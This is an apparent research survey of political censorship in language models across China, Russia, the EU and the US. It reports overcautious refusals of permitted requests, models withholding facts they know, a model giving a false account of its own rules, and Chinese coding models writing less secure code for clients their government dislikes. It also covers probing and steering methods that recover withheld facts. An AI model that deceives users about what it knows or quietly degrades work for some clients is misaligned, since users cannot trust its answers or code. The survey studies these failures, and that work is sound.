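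The subtitle of Samokhodskyi's *I tested Russia's AI* says that Alice knows the truth but was "trained to lie". The recording supports the claim that Alice knows the truth, unless it took the facts from a web search, but doesn't show that it was trained to lie, because a filter can overwrite an answer without any change to the model's training. Alice's Russian answers, which included the claim that the Bucha massacre was staged, are harder to explain. They could come from Russian state media in the pretraining data, from post-training or from hidden instructions.

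Samokhodskyi found more propaganda in answers to Russian speakers, whereas Noels and colleagues found that YandexGPT refused most in Russian. These results seem to conflict, but Noels and colleagues asked the model YandexGPT 4 Lite about politicians, while Samokhodskyi asked the Alice service about the war, more than a year later.

Alice may also have moved from refusing questions to repeating the official line, a change like the one in Qwen's image models, but nobody has put the same questions to its earlier and later versions. *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports that Alice and Marusia, a rival from the social network VKontakte, refused questions about Bucha and the status of Donetsk and Luhansk. Valery Fadeyev, who heads the Kremlin's human rights council, complained about the refusals, so at least one official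 wanted the companies to answer more than they did.

Excessive caution also appears in Kandinsky, a Russian image generator. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) reports that Kandinsky produced images for 51 percent of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while the American generator Midjourney did so for all of them. Kandinsky rejected prompts containing the word "Ukraine" and even some that used the Kremlin's own term, the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities. These refusals look more like the result of a crude filter than an attempt to promote the official account.

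All of this evidence concerns finished services or models, and none of it isolates what Russian developers remove from their training data. Samokhodskyi had EU funding and argues that Europe should treat such chatbots as a security risk. He is more careful on his method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, where he says he does not try to prove intent or infer causes.

### European models and sanctioned media

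The EU has banned the distribution of several Russian state outlets since March 2022, but their claims still appear in chatbots' answers. BB.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026) describes an Estonian study in which at least 12 answers from the French company Mistral referred to sanctioned sources. It also reports an April 2026 test by NewsGuard, in which Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about Russia, Iran and China 50 percent of the time in English and 56.6 percent in French.

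No European law requires Mistral to repeat a foreign government's falsehoods. A chatbot can spread them simply because they are easy to find and the developer does too little to reject them. Other companies have the same problem. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that researchers were still finding such citations in July 2026.

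The Latvian company Tilde filtered its pretraining data for propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model, which has 30 billion weights, covers 34 European languages and was built with EU support. The developers removed pages from web domains that were under EU sanctions or on blacklists, including those of Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so they used an algorithm to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

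The sanctions didn't require Tilde to filter its data, but its first step relied on governments to define which sources counted as propaganda. The second step, a topic filter, was Tilde's own and much less precise. It can't distinguish a Kremlin article about the war from an independent Russian journalist's report on it, so it deletes both. Whether the corpus became more truthful depends on how much of each the filter removed.

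Because the topic filter covered only Russian text, TildeOpen could still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Latvian or English pages. The filter might therefore make its answers about the war more accurate, even in Russian, but leave out details that only Russian sources reported. Bergmanis and colleagues tested grammar, reading comprehension, exam questions and translation, which would not reveal either effect. They also compared TildeOpen with other companies' models rather than with an unfiltered version.

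### American models and foreign leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests how much restriction can arise without a domestic rule. In March 2026, the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

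The Board sent every request five times, in English and from Australia, with the cloud providers' optional content filters turned off. On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests about restrictive places and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. Leaving out the two DeepSeek models barely changes these averages. The American models refused about 34 and 16 percent, respectively, by a rough calculation from the published averages.

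The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Company | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
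| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Llama and Gemini 3 Pro show gaps about as large as DeepSeek's, so a 30-point gap on this test can arise without a Chinese data rule. However, DeepSeek's figures combine China with four other countries, so the effect for China alone may be stronger.

The two Google models are the most informative pair. Both were made by one company under the same country's laws and probably learned from similar text, yet one refused almost a third of the requests about restrictive places and the other refused none. American law can't explain that difference and the information environment probably can't either, so choices in post-training are a more likely cause.

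Local law doesn't fully predict the refusals. Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama also wrote every flyer the Board requested about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The models may have learned a rough idea of which leaders are sensitive subjects, either from their training text or from post-training meant to keep users safe. The Board suspects that both contributed but could not separate their effects.

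Some refusals included false statements about the model's own rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, sometimes saying that it could not criticise any political leader. It wrote all five flyers requested about Donald Trump. When *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) publicised the results in August, Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not respond.

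Refusing to criticise a government is different from approving of it. The Board also asked the models whether users should support each government, and those that answered said yes more often for permissive governments than for restrictive ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest when the government was restrictive, but 57 percent of those answers mentioned risk. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) likewise found that models generally favour democratic leaders, though they rated authoritarian ones more favourably when asked in Mandarin.

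These tests measure willingness to help and political opinion, not factual accuracy. A model that won't write a flyer about Xi might still give a truthful account of June 1989. The Board also used only two kinds of request for critical material. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but the Board doesn't seem to have favored Meta, since Llama had one of the wider gaps.

### Governments that test foreign models

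The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models. According to the summary of the full results in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones. The figure for the American models was 2 to 3 percent.

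CAISI ran the DeepSeek models' weights on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the results. If the American range covers both languages, the American models' scores differed by at most about 1 point between English and Chinese, while V3.1's differed by 7. Text that all developers can collect is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of V3.1's larger gap. V3.1 might have learned from a larger share of Chinese text, its developer might have filtered that text, or post-training might have taught it to answer differently in Chinese.

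CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. For each question, Kimi agreed on average with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Because the questions changed, these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones and don't show that Kimi was more censored than V3.1.

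CAISI, the evaluator, has a clear interest in the result. The White House plan directed it to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship, according to a letter by Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, that quotes the plan. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that reliance on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and independent audits had similar findings. But a test built only from Chinese government narratives can't show whether American models are as likely to repeat American government narratives.

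The measurements also don't show whether censorship in Chinese models has changed since 2025. The CAISI report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards, but neither includes a censorship score.

European governments have made similar assessments. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* warns that DeepSeek hides key information about Estonia's security and adds Chinese propaganda. CEPA, a think tank, describes a study with Swedish government funding that found that content controls in Chinese models reach well beyond subjects that are sensitive within China. An intelligence service knows its country's security well, but its job is to warn of foreign threats, so its judgement is more credible when outsiders can repeat the test.

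### The evidence by jurisdiction

The table groups models by where their developer is based.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Failures found | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Standards that cover training data, post-training and the running service | Refusal, omission, and false or official accounts of events | Many audits, some with good controls, but none isolates the data rule |
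| Russia | A ban on "false information" about the armed forces, which covers publication | Refusal, Kremlin claims in Russian, and a correct answer overwritten by the service | One large study of political figures, one audit with seven questions per language, and one study of images |
| European Union | A ban on distributing sanctioned Russian outlets, with no list of political text to remove from training data | False foreign claims and citations of sanctioned outlets | Mostly press accounts of audits, and no test of what Tilde's filter did to answers |
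| United States | No general rule on political content, only conditions for models that federal agencies buy | Refusal to criticise some foreign leaders, with false explanations | One large, well-controlled test, but with few kinds of request and no measure of factual accuracy |

The countries that would make the most useful comparisons have been studied the least. Russia controls political information strictly but regulates training data less explicitly than China does, so a large audit of Russian models on factual questions could show how much a state can influence models' answers without detailed data standards. Models built in India or the Gulf could add other legal systems to the comparison, but neither Noels and colleagues nor the Oversight Board tested any.

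### Separating law, data, market and company choice

A model's country of origin can affect its answers in several ways. Yandex, which makes the assistant Alice, operates under Russian law, has plenty of Russian text to train on, serves mainly Russian speakers and makes its own decisions about risk. Any of these could lead Alice to repeat the Kremlin's account of Bucha. Alice and ChatGPT differ in all of these respects, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one.

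Asking one model the same question in several languages holds the company and its home country's laws constant. In Samokhodskyi's audit, DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin claims in two of its seven Russian answers but in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Chinese law applies to DeepSeek in every language, so Russian text in its corpus is a plausible cause, though two answers are very little evidence. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale. He had three American models score 20 statements about the war in 112 languages, producing 67,200 scores, and found that the language could change a model's assessment. The 37-country audit by Waight and colleagues also suggests an effect of language that doesn't depend on Chinese law.

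However, such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training data, because a company can also filter each language differently or train the model to be more careful in the language of its home market. Alice is an extreme case, since the service blocked questions in English but answered similar ones in Russian.

Studies can also keep the language fixed and compare models from different developers. *What does AI think about Ukraine?*, by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua and its partner OpenBabylon, tested 27 downloadable models from several countries on 2,803 English questions, each with four possible answers ranging from pro-Ukrainian to pro-Russian. Using only English prompts and downloadable models removes differences in prompt language and in the hosted service, but law, corpus and post-training still vary together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Chang, Weener and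 colleagues (2025) found that national biases differ between companies as well as countries, so a single model can't represent its country.

Comparing models from the same country or company shows how much developers' choices matter. The Oversight Board's results for Google are the clearest example. Liu and colleagues changed only the country named in a request. This method shows whether a model treats that country differently from others, but not why.

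TildeOpen is a practical starting point for isolating the effect of a data rule because its developers have named their main data sources and described the filter. Another team could train two smaller models on those sources, one with the sanctions list and topic filter and one without, give both the same post-training, and ask them about the war in Russian, Latvian and English. If the filtered model repeated fewer Kremlin claims but also gave fewer correct facts from independent Russian reporting, the experiment would measure both the benefit and the drawback of a government-defined filter.

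## Evidence from inside models on missing and withheld facts

If a model can state a fact, the data filter did not remove it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, states that a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. Researchers can therefore limit how much a filter could explain by testing which facts a model can still state. The downloadable Chinese models they have tested still contained most of the well-known facts.

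### Recovering facts from Chinese models

Casademunt and colleagues wanted questions that a Chinese model tends to answer falsely. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects: COVID, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen Square in 1989, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for misinformation to 100 for accuracy. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, two to ten per subject. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

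A refusal scored 50, so the selection favoured questions the model answers falsely over questions it declines. The error rates below therefore don't measure how often the model misleads ordinary users. The selection also made hidden knowledge harder to find, because a model that knew nothing about a subject would have scored badly on it too.

To get reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008, the facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia inspired it.

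The main test used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Each answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each answer stated, contradicted or left out each fact. On average, a single answer from the larger model stated 45 percent of the facts, compared with 14 percent for the smaller model.

The researchers then tried several general ways of getting franker answers without giving the model any facts about the 12 subjects. The most effective were showing the model truthful answers to unrelated questions, having it continue plain text instead of replying in a chat, and training it briefly on examples of honesty about other matters. They also tried the first two methods, which need no training, on three much larger models. In the table, a fact counts as stated if a model stated it more often than it contradicted it over ten answers.

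| Model | Stated in ordinary answers | Stated with the best method | Contradicted with the best method | Never mentioned with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26% | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26% | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41% | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 81% | 7% | 12% |

In ordinary answers, DeepSeek-R1 failed to state 74 percent of the facts. With the best method, that fell to 8 percent, so missing knowledge can't explain about nine tenths of its original failures. The same calculation gives a little over half for Qwen3-32B. The true shares could be higher, because a fact that no method recovered may still be in the model.

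The experiments on filtered biology text suggested testing whether facts come back when a model is trained further on unrelated material. In the smaller Qwen model they did, with the share of facts it stated rising from 26 to 73 percent after training on general honesty examples. Even training on ordinary chat examples made its answers more truthful. The researchers suggest that such training may partly undo the training that taught the model to censor.

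Some of the recovered facts are weak evidence of hidden knowledge because a model could have guessed them. A question about why the authorities detained Liu Xiaobo already states that they detained him, and a model that treats the official account as doubtful could guess that a protest ended badly. But a model is unlikely to guess the link to Charter 77 or the year the founder of Falun Gong left China.

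### How well the models judge their own answers

Recovering a fact from a model doesn't show why the model usually omits or denies it. The model might have learned two accounts and be repeating the more common one, as a base model trained on one-sided text would. To test whether the models recognised their own falsehoods, Casademunt and colleagues had each Qwen model judge its earlier answers as if another model had written them. The researchers excluded answers on which their accuracy measures disagreed.

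Qwen3-32B flagged 81 percent of its false answers and 8 percent of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on false and truthful answers, was 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4.1-mini scored 92 percent on the same answers. The smaller model flagged 96 percent of its false answers but also 29 percent of its truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83 percent.

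A model that gives an answer and then correctly classifies it as false most likely represented it as false when it gave the answer. This points to withheld knowledge, and it would make the answer dishonest in the narrow sense. A model that had read only the official account would have little reason to reject it, and one that repeated the account because it was more common in the training text would probably also judge it to be true.

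When the researchers instead asked each model directly whether its last response contained inaccuracies, the larger model's balanced accuracy fell to 75 percent. The smaller model's fell to 34 percent, worse than guessing, because it reported errors in truthful answers more often than in false ones. Post-training may have taught it to defend the official line when answering follow-up questions too. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model lacks the facts because it denies that its answer was inaccurate.

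A model could also spot its own false answers without knowing the right ones. It may have learned to distrust official-sounding language, since the false answers in this test probably praised or defended the government more often than the truthful ones did. It may also recognise that it had been guessing. A researcher could rule out the first explanation by including accurate official statements and false criticisms in the test. Until someone does, a model's recovery of specific facts is stronger evidence of what it knows than its judgement of its own answers.

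Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activity. The training examples were pairs of identical statements, one made under an instruction to be accurate and the other under an instruction to be inaccurate. On the censored answers, the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 71 percent for the larger model and 83 percent for the smaller one. The researchers take this as more evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

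That conclusion goes a little too far, because the same probes did poorly on ordinary facts. On a standard set of questions about common misconceptions, the smaller model's probe ranked a false answer above a true one 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and the larger model's probe did so 61 percent of the time. A probe that hardly separates true from false on ordinary subjects may be detecting something else on political ones, such as an evasive tone.

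Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained stronger probes on a much larger set of examples and reused the 90 questions. On all but the smallest of six models, the probes ranked false political answers above truthful ones at least 98 percent of the time. The test included only answers that another model had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. It left out borderline answers, which could be much harder to classify.

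### Recognising a subject is different from knowing the facts

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested what a probe's success shows. He paired each of 24 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang with a similar question on a subject China does not censor. In all nine downloadable models he tested, a probe separated the two groups perfectly at every layer he examined.

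Probes did just as well at separating questions about food from questions about technology. They also scored perfectly when Frank shuffled the "sensitive" and "control" labels at random. In a model such as Qwen3-8B, the internal activity for each question is a list of 4,096 numbers. With only 48 questions, there is almost always a boundary that separates any two groups, so a perfect score on the training questions is not evidence of anything in particular.

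A better test is to train the probe on five subjects and try it on the sixth. At the best layer, the probes averaged 94 to 100 percent accuracy across eight models, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance on questions left out of their training. This shows that the models have some general representation of political sensitivity. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was one of the models that scored 99 percent, so such a representation isn't evidence of Chinese censorship. It also doesn't show that a model has learned what happened, since a model could represent Tiananmen as a sensitive subject after training on a few passing references, without having learned that anyone died.

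To find out whether the representation affects answers, Frank altered it while the model was running. He calculated a direction **v** in the model's activity that distinguished sensitive questions from the others, then changed the activity **h** to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

where **v** has length 1 and *α* sets the strength of the change. Frank reports that this produced accurate answers in three of four models. The improvement was small, however. Of 32 answers from those three models, 15 were accurate before the change and 17 afterwards. Evasive answers fell from six to four. Two extra accurate answers are little evidence that the models had been withholding facts, especially since nearly half the answers were accurate to begin with.

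The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave wrong answers. It described the wrong event in 39 percent of its responses, for example replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and gave the wrong date in another 20 percent. Frank concludes that in this model the direction also carries factual knowledge. The strength of the change could also explain some of the errors. Setting *α* = 1 removes the component along **v** exactly, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. At *α* = 8, the formula reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Still, the same kind of change along a direction for harmful requests caused no wrong-event errors, so general damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain them.

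Frank's clearest evidence of withheld knowledge comes from simply asking a model questions. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, accurately answered all 32 of his politically sensitive questions in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its training text evidently contained the facts in at least one language.

A follow-up paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), traced how Qwen3-8B and two American models go from recognizing a subject to refusing to answer. A small component in the middle layers starts the process, and components in later layers strengthen it. Such a mechanism can block an answer without erasing any facts from the model.

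Refusals can also appear or disappear when a model's knowledge has hardly changed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, examined a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity had modified to remove censorship. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of sensitive topics. When its weights were rounded to 8 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run, it refused all ten. Rounding is very unlikely to delete facts about exactly those subjects. But Perplexity had trained the model further, so the facts it stated may not all have come from the original training text.

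### A base model that sometimes prefers the official account

Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, measured which of several statements a model finds most likely. He wrote 31 true statements about subjects that China censors and set each against false statements that fit the official narrative. The score is the log-probability margin:

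$$L(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(s_k \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1}), \qquad \text{margin} = L(\text{true}) - \max_i L(\text{false}_i)$$

Here *c* is a short opening phrase, *s*ₖ is the *k*th of the *n* tokens in a statement *s*, and *L*(*s*) is the log-probability of the whole statement. The margin is the log-probability of the true statement minus that of the most likely false one, and a positive margin counts as a pass. If the true statement has a log-probability of −40 and the false ones have −42, −45 and −50, the margin is −40 − (−42) = 2. The model then assigns the true statement about seven times the probability of the most likely false one, because *e*² ≈ 7.4.

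Sanchez sorted the statements into four levels of wording. Qwen3-8B-Base passed 14 of the 31:

| Wording | Statements | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Pointed | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Accusatory | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Provocative | 5 | 1 | 20% |

He interprets this as suppression, meaning that the model has the knowledge but post-training makes it less likely to express that knowledge as the wording becomes more hostile. But Qwen3-8B-Base, as a base model, has not been through post-training. If it favors an official account, that tendency must come from pretraining, whether through the data filter, the information environment or chat-style examples that Alibaba may have mixed into the corpus.

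The levels also test different facts. The neutral item on Tiananmen covers the army's deployment against protesters in 1989, and the model passed it with a margin of +17.96. The provocative item covers the censorship of discussion of the massacre within mainland China, and the model failed it with a margin of −17.56. A model could have read far more about the crackdown than about the later censorship of discussion about it. To isolate the effect of wording, Sanchez would have needed to word the same fact at all four levels.

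Ignorance could explain many of the failures. In the published examples that list the alternatives, each true statement competes with three false ones, so a model with no relevant knowledge would pass about a quarter of the time. Qwen3-8B-Base passed 6 of the 22 non-neutral statements, or 27 percent. It passed 8 of the 9 neutral statements, which is much harder to explain by luck, so it had probably learned most of those facts.

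The margin also depends on phrasing. It adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, so longer or more awkward statements tend to score lower whether or not they are true. Averaging over several phrasings of each statement would reduce this effect.

Sanchez then trained a small add-on to the model on 15 of the facts and tested it on the other 16. He reports that it raised the pass rate on those 16 from an average of 6.5 percent to between 11 and 39 percent, depending on the model and the type of add-on. But the 6.5 percent doesn't fit his result for Qwen3-8B-Base. If that model passes 45 percent of the statements without the add-on, random samples of those statements should also average about 45 percent. The two parts of the paper may calculate the probabilities differently. Until someone explains the mismatch, the add-on's results are poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

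### What changes after pretraining

Comparing a base model with its finished version can show what post-training changed. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model to reproduce another's internal activity on ordinary prompts. They then used 518 groups of ten prompts each to look for topics on which the two models still differed.

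In both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese subjects stood out more than any other group. They were between four and five standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts, depending on the measure. The signal was weaker in a DeepSeek model, at 0.9 or 1.8 standard deviations. In Meta's Llama 2, prompts on these subjects stood out less than the average group.

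This suggests that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the comparison can't distinguish behaviour that a developer installed on purpose from other effects of post-training. They had only one control pair, and a difference in internal activity doesn't show whether the model gained, lost or concealed any facts.

Post-training can also change a model's politics in a direction that no Chinese rule requires. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed base and instructed models on an American partisan scale. The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to the centre, while the instructed version was close to strong Democrats.

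### Calibration on suppressed subjects

No published study appears to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on subjects that a government censors. The closest measurements use questions about particular cultures and languages. *MSQA* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 59 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 68 for Qwen3-Next and 57 for ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-lite on culturally specific questions. Most of the models it covers were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence.

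American models were overconfident on the same questions, though less so, with errors of 34 points for GPT-5.2 and 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, a 2025 benchmark of 12 models, found worse calibration on questions tied to one language than on general ones. Some overconfidence about Chinese history is therefore likely even without censorship. To isolate the effect of censorship, a researcher would have to compare models' calibration on censored facts with their calibration on uncensored Chinese facts that are about equally obscure.

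Refusals can make a model look overconfident. In a multiple-choice test, *PROOF* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B was 98 percent confident on average but only 7 percent accurate. Much of the gap arose because the model chose "I don't know" for almost every question, and the calculation counted its confidence in that choice as confidence in a wrong answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that trained refusals can look as confident as correct answers when researchers measure confidence by how predictable the words are. A model trained to refuse questions about Tiananmen could look badly overconfident even though it had made no claim about the event.

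The self-judgement results are only a partial substitute. They show how well a model separates true answers from false ones, which *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) treats as a different property from calibration. A model that gave its true answers 90 percent confidence and its false ones 80 percent would separate them perfectly, but if half its answers were false, it would be 85 percent confident on average and right only 50 percent of the time. Casademunt and colleagues recorded yes-or-no judgements, so their results can't show this kind of error.

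Sanchez's margins are also a poor measure of confidence. On his provocative Tiananmen item, the model gave a false statement about 42 million times the probability of the true one, but much of that ratio could come from phrasing. In a test of small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that correct and incorrect answers had almost the same average log-probability per token. Answers about events after the models' training cutoffs tended to have lower confidence than answers about earlier events, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Events after a cutoff resemble facts that a filter has removed completely, so low confidence on a censored event would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't know about it.

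A model that withholds knowledge can state a falsehood fluently and then reject it when asked to judge it, so its wording and its judgement would suggest opposite levels of confidence. Researchers could look for the cause of overconfidence by asking the model for a percentage confidence with each answer to the 90 questions, first under ordinary conditions and then with the methods that recover withheld facts. If calibration improved sharply in the second round, post-training would be the likely cause of much of the original overconfidence. Any remaining calibration error beyond that on comparable uncensored facts could come from the filter or the information environment.

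### Why the facts are still there

China's standards limit prohibited content to 5 percent of a source, so a corpus that meets them can still contain some banned text. What remains could be enough for a model to learn about a well-known event. If 10,000 documents mention a fact and a filter removes 95 percent of them, about 500 remain. If only 20 documents mention it, one would remain on average, with a 36 percent chance that none would.

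The recovery test mostly covers the first kind of fact. Casademunt and colleagues asked for questions about the best-known aspects of each subject and kept only facts that appeared repeatedly in GPT-4.1-mini's output. Their results therefore can't rule out that a filter removed the names of minor dissidents or the details of local protests.

Foreign-language text is another likely source of the facts. The published questions are in English, and so are GLM-Z1's accurate answers. Developers have reasons to collect more such text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, with a larger multilingual part meant to capture less common knowledge from different cultures. China's requirement to filter every language took effect only in November 2025, after Alibaba had released Qwen3. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, could still state about 81 percent of the facts,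 but its developers may have collected much of the text before the requirement took effect.

The evidence is consistent with partial filtering and with foreign text as a source, but some developers may also have hardly filtered political text at all. The models could also have learned the facts in post-training on answers from uncensored models. This is less plausible as the main source, because Qwen3-8B-Base preferred the true statement on eight of nine neutral items before any post-training.

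Testing the same facts in Chinese and English would help separate these explanations. The questions should cover censored events reported mostly in Chinese and uncensored events with similar coverage. If the recovery methods worked on the uncensored events but not on the censored ones, the text about the censored events was probably missing from the corpus. Researchers would still need the developer's filtering records to tell whether the company removed that text or censors deleted it before the company collected its data.

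## Effects beyond the restricted topics

Chinese models refuse some requests that no Chinese rule covers. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested, for example, refused more than a quarter of the political requests set in invented towns. Training aimed at Chinese politics may also have made the models refuse other political requests, or the developers may have made them cautious about politics everywhere. Ozerov found that some models add official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China, even in tasks only loosely related to politics. One of them was OpenAI's newest image model, so models developed outside China can do this too.

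### Code for politically sensitive clients

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes worse code for clients that the Chinese government dislikes (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The researchers used 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They told the model who the code was for, using phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong". They tried 121 combinations of phrases and repeated every prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. They ran the weights themselves, so the service filter could not have affected the answers.

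Another language model scored the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt named no client, and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

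That comparison is weak evidence by itself. Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers, and if the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers, the gap has a *p*-value of about 0.03. Among 120 comparisons, chance would produce about two increases of that size. A pattern across related phrases is harder to attribute to chance, and CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. But it doesn't give the rate for each topic or mention a correction for the number of tests.

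The effect on refusals was much larger, and the restriction on Falun Gong, a religious movement, extended to requests for ordinary software. R1 refused to write code for the group in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Before some of these refusals, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, so the model evidently had the skill.

Hirundo, a company that modifies models, ran a narrower but stricter test on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. As Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, explains, the model had to build the same web service again and again, with logins and storage for private text. Only the client's name changed. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from a public benchmark, which is more reliable than asking another model whether code looks safe. *Measurements of censorship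 and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* gives the absolute rates behind the company's headline percentages:

| Client | Compared with | Problem | Rates | Apps built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | At least one attack succeeded | 70% and 59% | 190 and 190 |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Neutral client | Any user could read everyone's private text | Nearly half and about a third | 190 and 380 |
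| US defence contractor, with a security instruction | Neutral client, with the same instruction | At least one attack succeeded | 74% and 59% | 70 and 140 |

The first and third gaps each have a *p*-value of about 0.025 by a simple calculation, so they are probably real for this task. But Hirundo tested only one task in depth, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. The company also chose extreme cases as clients. The result shows that a client's name can change the security of Qwen3-Coder's code, but not how often this happens in normal programming.

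In a third test, by the consultancy Booz Allen, three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, according to the technical appendix to *What's in America's Code*. Qwen3-Coder again had the largest increase, about 130 percent. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models tested, including the American one, Claude Opus 4.6.

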